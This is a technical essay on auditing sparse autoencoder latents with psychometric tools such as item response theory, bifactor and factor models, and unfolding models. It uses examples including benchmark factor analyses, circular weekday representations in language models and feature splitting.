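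Less sparse SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs should have fewer such gaps. But latents in the less sparse SAEs can respond to several letters at once, so the trait they share might be broader than "starts with S". Probes avoid the sparsity penalty, but training one requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. When good labels are available, the existing metrics are simpler. Item response theory seems most promising for latents whose concept nobody has named, if an auditor can find matching latents in SAEs of sufficiently different designs.

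### A trait that most tokens don't have

Item response models usually assume that the trait has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is plausible for arithmetic ability but less so for starting with S. Most tokens don't have that property, and it makes little sense to say that "dog" has less of it than "table".

The assumption affects the example directly. Suppose all ten of the other detectors fire on "short", each with $a=2$ and $b=0$. The detectors alone would push the estimate of $\theta$ up without limit, and the normal distribution pulls it back towards 0. The most probable value satisfies

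$$\theta = \frac{20}{1+e^{2\theta}},$$

which gives $\theta=1.32$. The residual for a silent latent is then −3.76 instead of −7.39, even though the detectors agree completely.

Zero-inflated models assume that a share $\pi$ of respondents lack the trait entirely. The probability of a pattern of scores $x$ is

$$P(x) = \pi\,\mathbf{1}[x=0] + (1-\pi)\int \prod_i P_i(\theta)^{x_i}\bigl(1-P_i(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_i}\,\phi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

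where $\mathbf{1}[x=0]$ is 1 if every item is silent and 0 otherwise, and $\phi$ is the distribution of the trait among those who have it. Since detectors sometimes fire by mistake, an auditor would replace the first term with a small firing rate for each. If $\phi$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the estimate for "short" rises to 2.2 and the residual is −9.3. A word on which every detector is silent would still end up in the group without the trait.

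Unipolar models let the trait run from zero upwards, which suits symptoms of addiction, for example, because most people have none. One version is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{\lambda_i\theta^{\eta_i}}{1+\lambda_i\theta^{\eta_i}}, \qquad \theta\ge0.$$

In the unipolar model, $\theta=0$ means that the trait is absent and the item never fires. Substituting $\theta=e^t$ turns the model back into the two-parameter logistic model, with trait level $t$ and discrimination $\eta_i$. A unipolar model with a log-normal trait therefore fits the data exactly as well as the ordinary model with a normal trait, unless some tokens are at exactly zero. The unipolar model gives the scale a more sensible meaning, but an auditor would still need zero inflation to account for the many tokens that don't start with S.

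## Bifactor models fitted to AI benchmark scores, and what a one-factor fit leaves open

Psychometric studies of AI benchmarks, in which the respondents are language models, show how bifactor models behave on very large tables. They also raise a problem for anyone auditing latents, since a single factor can appear without a single cause, and even a good one-factor fit does not rule this out.

### Six structures for 4,287 language models

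Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of 4,287 models to about 20,700 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning.

They compared six structures. The simplest two are a model with a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark and a model with only one general factor. In a second-order structure, a general factor affects the questions only through the benchmark factors. In a correlated structure, the benchmark factors can correlate freely. The last two are a bifactor model with a group factor for each benchmark and a version of it in which the group factors can correlate.

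A model with all 20,700 questions would be too large to fit, so the researchers drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times. They also refitted the structures after shuffling which questions belonged to which benchmark. If a structure fits well only because it is flexible, shuffling should barely worsen its fit.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | CFI after shuffling | AUC on held-out answers |
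|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark factors | 0.090 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.059 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Second-order | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

AUC is the chance that a structure gives a higher predicted score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The bifactor model ranked second on fit to the correlations and first on prediction. Hardy and colleagues preferred it to the correlated bifactor model, which they treated as an upper limit on what flexibility could achieve. None of the six structures reached the conventional CFI of 0.95, although five met the convention for RMSEA.

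A single general factor clearly explains a lot, raising CFI from 0.34 to 0.76. The case for the group factors is weaker. The bifactor model improves CFI over the one-factor model by 0.083 with the true groups, but it still improves it by 0.037, nearly half as much, when the groups are shuffled. The correlated bifactor model fits better with shuffled groups than the ordinary bifactor model does with the true ones. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some real similarities between questions, such as a shared answer format, cut across the benchmarks. They may be right, but the flexibility of the bifactor models would produce the same result.

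The predictions are also inconclusive. The bifactor model outperformed the independent-factors model by only 0.01. Its large lead over the correlated-factors model is hard to attribute to overfitting, because the correlated-factors model has fewer free parameters. That model adds 15 correlations between factors, while the bifactor model adds a second loading for each of 30 or more questions. Perhaps the software had trouble estimating the correlated factors. Four of the six group factors in the bifactor model had reliabilities of only 0.25 to 0.29, so their scores are mostly noise.

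### Why bifactor models tend to fit best

The San Francisco probes can illustrate how a bifactor model gains an unwarranted advantage. Suppose the second-order model correctly describes those nine probes, except that the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz probes share some error, perhaps because the auditor trained both on the same travel guides. The shared error raises their correlation from 0.61 to 0.71 and doesn't change the other correlations.

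The bifactor model still fits exactly. With general loadings of 0.6, the correlations left to explain among the three landmark pairs are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.25, and group loadings of 0.59, 0.59 and 0.42 reproduce them. Three group loadings can match any three positive leftovers, as long as no item's explained variance exceeds 100%. The second-order model could raise the correlation between the bridge and Alcatraz probes only by giving both larger loadings on the landmark factor. Both would then correlate more strongly with the technology and sports probes than the cable-car probe does, and in the data they don't. The bifactor model therefore fits better because it treats a shared error as part of the landmark factor.

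Murray and Johnson (2013) made this argument about intelligence tests. In their simulations, the bifactor model fit better even when the data came from a second-order structure, because the data also contained small complications that neither model included.

Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the Complexity of Item Response Theory Models*, tested flexibility more directly. They drew 1,000 data sets at random from all the possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so the data usually had no meaningful structure, and fitted several models to each. The bifactor model tended to fit these data sets well and the one-factor model rarely did, even though the one-factor model had one more free parameter. Criteria that penalise a model for its number of parameters therefore don't fully correct for a bifactor model's flexibility.

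Defenders of the bifactor model can point out that fit indices don't always favour it. Morgan, Hodge and colleagues (2015) simulated data from correlated-factors, second-order and bifactor models. The indices favoured the correlated-factors model more often than not when it had generated the data. But they tended to favour the bifactor model when the data came from a second-order model, and all the models usually fitted well in absolute terms. Defenders can also point out that a second-order model is a bifactor model with extra constraints, so choosing the bifactor model may be a harmless generalisation if the aim is only to divide up variance. The choice does matter to someone who wants to know whether the group factors are real, so Watts, Poore and Waldman (2019) asked for riskier tests than fit, such as whether the factors are reliable and relate to outside measures as they should.

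An auditor of latents could also shuffle the groups, which takes little extra work. If the landmark, technology and sports groups are real, a shuffled bifactor model, with one probe from each context in every group, should fit little better than a single factor. If the shuffled model fits nearly as well as the model with the original groups, the original model's good fit is not evidence for the three contexts. *AI Cartography* notes that nobody has studied whether bifactor models exaggerate general factors in language-model data as they do in human data.

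### A general factor, or the size of the model

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) got an even simpler result in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, where they analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct.

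However, the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. The same researchers gave ten models a visual pattern-completion test based on Raven's matrices, a classic reasoning test. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the test measures something separate, but a table that leaves out such tests can't reveal a second factor.

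Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that the general factor is an ability. Unlike people, language models have a known size, the number of parameters, which affects performance on almost everything. If a factor analysis leaves size out, the general factor may just measure size. Kearns also points out that developers tend to release only models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly, so factors found in one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

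To test the idea, Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. An ordinary analysis with five factors gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then made two changes, adding size to the model as an influence on the factors and replacing each score $s$ with

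$$\log\frac{s-c}{1-s},$$

where $c$ is the score one would expect from guessing. The dominant factor broke up into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But the thesis also includes a version with the transformed scores and without size, in which the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation broke up the factor, and adding size made almost no difference. On a task with two answer options, a rise from 94% to 99% is more than twice as large as a rise from 55% to 60% after the transformation, while the two are equal in the raw scores. Such a change in scoring can alter how many factors appear, and this may also affect analyses of SAE activations, which have a floor at zero.

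Model size accounts for part of what the tasks share. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation remained, and since the factors in this analysis may correlate with each other, the split into several factors doesn't rule out a general factor behind them. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose steeply and consistently with size, while most of the group factors hardly changed. A plain reading is that size is one cause of the general factor, and that others include training data and methods.

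### One factor without one cause

Federiakin (2025) writes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that test developers must show that the characteristic they want to measure causes the answers, which means ruling out competing explanations. Psychologists know of at least three ways a one-factor pattern can arise without a single cause.

The oldest is due to the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who put it to Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are $N$ independent causes, each with variance 1, and an item's score is the sum of a random share $p$ of them. The variance of item 1 is then $p_1N$. Items 1 and 2 have about $p_1p_2N$ causes in common, and this is their covariance, so their correlation is

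$$r_{12} = \frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N}\sqrt{p_2N}} = \sqrt{p_1p_2}.$$

Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give correlations of 0.45, 0.39 and 0.35. Testing a one-factor model requires more than three items. A fourth item with a share of 0.2 has correlations of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24 with the others. The products $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ are then exactly equal, at about 0.11, as a single factor requires. Each item's loading is $\sqrt p$, where $p$ is its share. A psychologist would find one general factor in these correlations, even though thousands of unrelated causes produced them.

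Thomson's model produces a one-factor fit only if there are many causes and the overlap between items is random. With 1,000 causes, two items that draw on 50% and 40% of them have 200 in common, give or take 8, and their correlation varies by about 0.02. With 20 causes, the overlap is 4, give or take 1, and the correlation varies by about 0.13, so a one-factor model would usually fail. Group factors would also appear if the questions in one benchmark all drew on the same region of causes.

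The model implies that each of the ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues draws on more than 58% of the causes ($0.76^2$), and that the average is 75%. Such high shares are more plausible for a benchmark with hundreds of varied questions than for a single exam question, because the benchmark might well use most of the facts and skills that distinguish one language model from another.

In the second explanation, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed this mutualism model for human intelligence. Ability $x_i$ grows at a rate $a_i$ towards a limit $K_i$, with support from the other abilities:

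$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\frac{x_ix_j}{K_i}.$$

Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$. Take four abilities whose limits are uncorrelated across people and equally variable, and let every $M_{ij}$ be 0.2. Solving the four equations gives

$$x_1 = \frac{1.5K_1 + 0.5K_2 + 0.5K_3 + 0.5K_4}{1.2},$$

and likewise for the others. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.67, and one factor with loadings of 0.82 fits perfectly. Something similar could happen in language models if learning to program, say, also improves their mathematics.

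VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, give a more general argument about data that researchers collect at a single point in time, or wave. Let the vector $\eta^t$ hold the values of the factors at time $t$, and let

$$\eta^t = B\eta^{t-1} + W^t.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the effects of the factors on themselves and each other, and $W^t$ is new random variation. VanderWeele and Batty assume that this variation fades over time and that the process converges. The items then depend on $\eta^0$ and the accumulated variation only through the limit of $B^t$. For two factors, this limit can have rank 2 only if $B$ is the identity matrix, so if either factor affects the other, at most one dimension remains.

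For example, suppose each new level of anxiety is 0.9 times the old level plus 0.1 times the old level of depression, and depression changes the same way in response to anxiety. Their sum never changes, but their difference shrinks by a fifth at each step. If they begin with equal variance and no correlation, and nothing else affects them, they correlate at 0.81 after five steps and 0.98 after ten. A questionnaire given by then would show one factor, even though each item still depends on only one of the two moods.

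VanderWeele and Batty give the example of anxiety and depression. Several factor analyses had concluded that questionnaires for the two measure one general distress. But studies that follow people over time find that each makes the other more likely later, so we would expect a single factor even if the two are distinct.

The proof depends heavily on the new variation fading. If 0.8 replaces 0.9 in the example and new, independent disturbances of equal size keep arriving, the correlation between anxiety and depression settles at 0.46, and a factor analysis with enough respondents would easily find two factors. VanderWeele and Batty accept that their assumption isn't always realistic, but defend it for traits that are fairly stable by mid-life. Their broader point, which doesn't require an equilibrium, is that causal effects between factors add to the correlations between items, and that a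 single wave of data can't show how much of a correlation comes from these effects.

### Fitting the correlations and predicting the answers

All the fit indices so far compare a model with a correlation matrix. A one-factor model can reproduce that matrix perfectly and still predict individual responses poorly. If nine detectors all have loadings of 0.3 on one factor, every correlation between them is 0.09 and the one-factor model has a CFI of 1. The factor explains only 9% of each detector's variance, so knowing a text's exact value on the factor would barely help predict which detectors respond to it.

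Hardy (2026), in *Refactor Analysis*, argues that a claim of unidimensionality is really a claim about the table of answers, namely that one number per respondent and one number per item are enough to reconstruct it. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the correlations between items and fit one factor, which gives a loading $v_j$ for each item.
2. Compute the correlations between respondents and fit one factor, which gives a loading $u_i$ for each respondent.
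3. Predict each entry of the table as $u_iv_j$.
4. Find the rising curve that best converts these predictions into the real answers, and measure the share of variance it explains.

A stricter version, Verifactor, predicts held-out blocks of the table, whose respondents and items were never used together in the same estimate. In simulations where one dimension generated the answers, the new measures agreed with the traditional ones. Across 200 public data sets of right-or-wrong answers, the traditional measures agreed closely with each other but were only weakly related to how well one dimension could reconstruct the answers, especially in the held-out blocks.

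The leaderboard results show the same gap between fit and prediction. The model with an independent factor for each benchmark had by far the worst fit to the correlations, with a CFI of 0.34, but it predicted held-out answers almost as well as the best structure. This can happen because a model can predict answers well within each benchmark while ignoring every relation between benchmarks.

Hardy recommends replacing ordinary correlations with the quadrant correlation, which did best on his 200 data sets, but this would be harmful in an SAE audit. For yes-or-no items, the quadrant correlation is the probability that two items agree minus the probability that they disagree. Two unrelated detectors that each fire on 1% of texts agree on 98% of texts, nearly always because neither fires, so their quadrant correlation is 0.96. Almost any set of rare detectors would therefore look unidimensional.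 Reconstructing the table is still a useful extra test, provided the auditor checks the firings separately from the zeros.

Better prediction also wouldn't identify the cause. In Thomson's model, the general factor explains half the variance of an item with a share of 0.5. It would help predict new answers just as a real common cause would.

### What a pass or a failure means for a latent

Suppose a latent fires on formal writing, and an auditor finds that one factor fits six detectors of formality. The language model may have a single feature for formality. Or it may represent hundreds of small cues separately, such as Latin-derived words, long sentences and the absence of contractions. Each detector would then respond to a random share of the cues, and the latent would add up many of them. Thomson's calculation shows that one factor could fit in this second case even if the cues were independent,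 and a good fit is even more likely in real texts, where the cues tend to occur together. Because one factor can fit in either case, a good fit doesn't show that the latent is atomic.

A poor one-factor fit is more informative than a good one. VanderWeele and Batty note the same asymmetry for questionnaires, where evidence of several factors counts against a single dimension. For a latent, this holds only if the sample represents all texts, the detectors' errors are unrelated, and the second factor doesn't come from the scoring or from a sparsity penalty that keeps detectors from activating together. If these conditions hold, the detectors track at least two things that vary separately, and the auditor must then check whether the latent responds to both.

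Thomson's model is also a problem only for certain latents. A latent that mixes two or three unrelated triggers has too few causes to look like a general factor, so it should still fail the test on a representative sample. The latents most likely to pass wrongly are those for broad qualities such as formality, politeness or technical difficulty, where many weak cues could add up.

An auditor can also remove a direction from a model's activations at an early layer and run the same text again, whereas a psychologist can't remove one cause of a person's intelligence and repeat the exam. If one formality feature is behind all six detectors, removing it should lower all their scores. Removing a single cue should have a small effect, and only on the detectors that use it. The same experiment can detect features that affect each other from layer to layer, because changing one would change the other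 at later layers. A recording from one layer can't show this, just as a single wave of questionnaires can't. The auditor needs candidate directions for the cues, and the most obvious place to look for them is a larger dictionary.

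## The days of the week: a feature that has two dimensions and no parts

When a one-factor model fails to fit, this normally suggests that the detectors respond to at least two things that vary separately, but the days of the week may be an exception. Several language models represent the seven days in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single factor can't describe it, yet there seems to be no way to divide it into two simpler features.

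### Finding the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such features in the dictionaries of SAEs. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a two-dimensional feature with a group of latents whose decoder directions are fairly similar, and searched for such groups as follows:

1. Cluster the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
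2. Reconstruct the model's activations with the latents of one cluster only, leaving out tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Plot the result along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and look for shapes that don't break down into simpler ones.

They sorted about 25,000 latents from GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. They found one circle for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century. The circles for days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B, an open model for which they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents. On the Mistral circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

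The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured the overall strength of the activation, so the complete shape is closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other convincing examples, and could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

### Whether models calculate with the circle

A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic, because adding two days would be a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, even though it has circles for both weekdays and months.

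They then intervened on the two better models. At the token for the day, they replaced the activation's position on the circle with another day's position and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the position's angle.

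Intervening on the plane from the SAE cluster also worked. The researchers subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative difference means the intervention succeeded. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a probe trained directly on that layer's activations. At layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the layer-8 probe gave 0.03.

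These experiments show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that the model computes the answer by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found the same circles in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that the model calculates the answer differently. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

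The representation of the sum has periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, but no period of 7 or 12. At that layer, 28 neurons account for most of the computation for both calendar questions and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on month questions sharpened only these base-10 periods.

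In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle seems to store the day or month, and a general adding mechanism does the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues' claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation for these tasks therefore now looks too strong, at least for this model. Mistral may work differently.

### Reducible features and two indices

Engels and colleagues also defined what it means for a feature to have parts. Let $\mathbf f$ be the vector that represents the feature on each input where it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of $\mathbf f$ gives two parts, $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$, that meet either of two conditions:

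- The feature is separable if the parts are independent, so that $p(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=p(\mathbf a)\,p(\mathbf b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture if $\mathbf b$ is zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and these inputs form a distribution that doesn't overlap with the rest: $p(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=w\,p(\mathbf a)\,\delta(\mathbf b)+(1-w)\,p(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)$. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has a dimension of its own.

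Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so each has an index that measures how close they come. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf f)=\min I(\mathbf a;\mathbf b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one part reveals about the other. The minimum is over all rotations. For points in a plane, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and calculate $I$ from the counts. A low value means that the feature is nearly separable.

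The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf f)=\max_{\mathbf v,\,c}\;P\!\left(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c)^2]}\right).$$

In a plane, this means finding the line with the largest share of points in a narrow band around it. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the band extends to a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. A high value suggests a mixture, because one component is then close to zero on many of the inputs.

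A constructed example shows how these indices differ from a one-factor test. Suppose the seven days are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon. For comparison, two unrelated yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is formal and whether it is in the past tense, put texts at the four corners of a square.

The square can be rotated so that its two coordinates are independent, so $S=0$. The heptagon's coordinates are strongly dependent at every rotation. Their mutual information is lowest, at $S=1.95$ bits, when an axis runs through one day and the other six days form pairs with the same coordinate along that axis. A line can pass through at most two corners of either shape, so $M_{0.1}$ is 2/7, or 0.29, for the days and 0.50 for the square. If each day had its own dimension, $M_{0.1}$ would be 6/7, or 0.86.

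The indices distinguish the circle from the square, but factor analysis cannot. Each shape has equal variance in every direction of the plane, so detectors that measure positions along fixed directions would have identical correlations for both. Factor analysis would find two factors in each case because it counts dimensions. The indices show whether the points divide into independent parts or parts that never occur together.

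The indices can also detect a mixture that a one-factor test misses. When a latent fires on two rare triggers and the auditor keeps only the texts where it fires, a single factor fits well, as an earlier example showed. But about half of those texts lack the first trigger, so the mixture index would be about 0.5 or higher.

The indices are better for shortlisting clusters than for making a final judgment about any one of them. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S\times(1-M_{0.1})$, averaged over several planes, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the indices put the months at 105th.

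### Seven weekday items

To see exactly how the one-factor test fails, suppose an auditor has a detector for each day, and each responds according to the angle between its own day and the day in the text. If the day in the text is at angle $\theta$, item $i$ has the score

$$x_i=\cos\!\left(\theta-\frac{2\pi i}{7}\right),\qquad i=0,\dots,6.$$

With all days equally common, the correlation between two items is

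$$r_{ij}=\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{7}\right).$$

The correlation is 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. A one-factor model requires $r_{12}r_{34}$ and $r_{13}r_{24}$ to be equal, but for the first four items they are 0.39 and 0.05, so the model fails. The correlation matrix has two eigenvalues of 3.5 and five of 0, which means that two dimensions of equal variance account for all the variance.

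The seven scores also add up to zero on every text. On a Monday text, the positive scores for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday cancel the negative scores for the other four days. The total therefore has no variance, and omega, which is a share of that variance, is undefined. If the detectors had independent errors, the total would be all error and omega would be 0.

Revelle and Condon's index $u$ would be at most 0.07 unless the auditor reversed some of the items, and the latent that mixed three unrelated contexts scored 0.08. So an auditor who relied on these statistics would rate the weekday feature as badly as the clearest mixture. A more representative sample wouldn't help either, because adding texts that mention no day leaves every correlation unchanged if all seven detectors score zero on them.

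### One circle or seven directions

Engels and colleagues thought the circle might represent time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the representation of Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in three models, reporting mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. It confirmed that the days form a circle but found almost nothing between them.

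Times of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far as times of day did. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

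The model also responded unevenly to steering. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation inwards from one of the days rather than around the circle towards the other. The researchers caution that part of the unevenness comes from the model's scores for the names of the days.

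These results make another interpretation more plausible. The model might have seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, with directions that happen to form a circle. The definition of a reducible feature doesn't allow for this, because it requires the parts to be at right angles, and a plane has room for only two such directions. (Taken literally, though, the formula for a mixture would count seven exact points as one, since a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the inputs.)

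The main argument for a single feature is that the days are arranged in calendar order, which would be unlikely if they were seven unrelated features. But Gupta and colleagues point out that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements, so the order might be a by-product of those correlations. The weekday feature has no parts by Engels and colleagues' definition, but it could still have seven in the sense that matters for atomicity.

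### How an SAE covers a curve

Whichever interpretation is right, the penalty on activations favors using one latent per day. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could reconstruct them with two latents at right angles, but activations can't be negative, so its offset would have to move the origin to $(-1,-1)$. The activations would then be $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$, which add up to 2 on average, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Seven latents, each pointing at one day and firing only on that day, would reconstruct the days just as exactly for a penalty of only $\lambda$.

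Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial points from a continuous circle. When the SAE had two latents, both fired on every point. An SAE with ten latents had decoder directions spread around the circle, and only some of its latents fired on each point. Engels and colleagues note that no choice of these ten directions is natural, since rotating the whole set would work equally well.

Because of this tiling, a factor analysis that uses the latents as items misses the circle. If each day is rare and no text mentions two, the correlations between the seven latents are close to zero, as they were for San Francisco contexts that never shared a text, so they reveal neither the circle nor its two dimensions. A test of the Monday latent alone, with several detectors for Monday as items, would still find a good one-factor fit. If the circle is the real feature, the Monday latent passes the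 test even though it captures only a fragment of that feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how common this is. A concept manifold is a curve or surface along which a model represents the values of one concept. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same latents fire everywhere on it.
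- In shattering, each latent fires on its own patch, with little overlap.
- In dilution, many latents overlap on each patch, and no small group accounts for the whole.

They first trained SAEs on artificial sums of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. As they allowed more latents to fire at once, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. They then trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested these SAEs on nine concepts, including days, years, colours, temperature and formality. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the set reconstructed the manifold.

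The reconstructions kept improving as more latents were used, well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold needs, which suggests dilution. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds, two latents would have been enough for a circle. The latents that fired most strongly in the weekday space specialised in different days. Their regions had the shapes Hindupur and colleagues had predicted from the SAE designs, with straight boundaries in standard SAEs and wedges in TopK SAEs.

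Bhalla and colleagues also tested which statistics can identify the latents that belong to one manifold. They compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ordinary correlation, on which factor analysis depends, failed to separate the three groups, as did the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues had used. The best two measures were the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and the couplings of an Ising model, which estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart once the other latents are taken into account.

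Nine latents are a small test, and cosine similarity did find the weekdays in two models. Whether it works probably depends on how the directions are spaced. Engels and colleagues linked Mistral latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours, so this threshold would link them all into one cluster. Five would have a similarity of only 0.31 and would not be linked.

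### Items that peak at one point

Psychologists have also had to deal with items whose scores peak at one point on a trait. Suppose people rate how comfortable they would find rooms at 16, 20 and 24 degrees. Someone who prefers 20 degrees gives low ratings to both the colder and the warmer room. In the factor model and the two-parameter logistic model, by contrast, a higher trait level always moves an item's score in the same direction. Clyde Coombs, an American psychologist, developed unfolding models for such ratings in the 1950s and 1960s. These models place people and items on the same scale, and an item's score is highest when the person's position matches the item's.

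A simple version shows what happens when someone applies factor analysis to these data. Let the score of item $i$ fall with the squared distance between the person's position $\theta$ and the item's position $\delta_i$:

$$x_i=-(\theta-\delta_i)^2=2\delta_i\theta-\theta^2-\delta_i^2.$$

The last term is a constant, so every item is a weighted sum of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$. If $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0, these two are uncorrelated, and factor analysis finds two factors. The first is the preferred temperature and the second is how extreme the preference is. But each person has only one number, $\theta$, and the second factor is its square.

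van Schuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, warn that researchers often interpret this artificial extra factor as a second, unrelated dimension. The weekday items behave in much the same way. Each peaks at one point of a single quantity, the position around the circle, and factor analysis needs two factors because the relation is curved.

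Unfolding models would therefore suit some groups of latents better than factor models. In Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs, latents for years respond smoothly over a limited range and overlap with others, as items in an unfolding model should. However, some of them respond to the last digit of the year and so peak every ten years, while an unfolding model allows only one peak. An auditor could check for extra peaks with the method in Polak (2011), *Item Analysis of Single-Peaked Response Data*, which estimates an item's curve without assuming a formula for it. For weekdays, the auditor would also need a circular version of the model, since a straight scale would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

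Unfolding also depends on overlap between items. If each of seven latents fires only on its own day, the data contain no information about which days are neighbours, and all 360 orders around the circle fit equally well. The order would have to come from the decoder directions or from the activations themselves.

Unfolding models can also be too lenient. One would easily fit the two senses of "too", with one sense at each end of a scale and no texts in the middle, so the auditor would have to look for inputs that fall between the peaks. Years and temperatures have many intermediate values, but the weekdays apparently don't, so a good fit would not show whether they are one feature or seven.

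## Splitting the Einstein latent: dictionaries of different sizes

Every test so far uses a table of scores to find a latent's parts, so none of them can separate two properties that always occur together. Researchers have also looked for parts in the decoder directions. If a latent's direction is a sum of directions for simpler features, it should be possible to split it into those directions even if the features never vary separately in the texts. The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which Leask and colleagues split into science, fame, Germany and a few other things.

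### Moving latents from one SAE to another

Where a small SAE has one broad latent, a larger SAE often has several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe a case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, a larger SAE would just describe the same features in finer detail.

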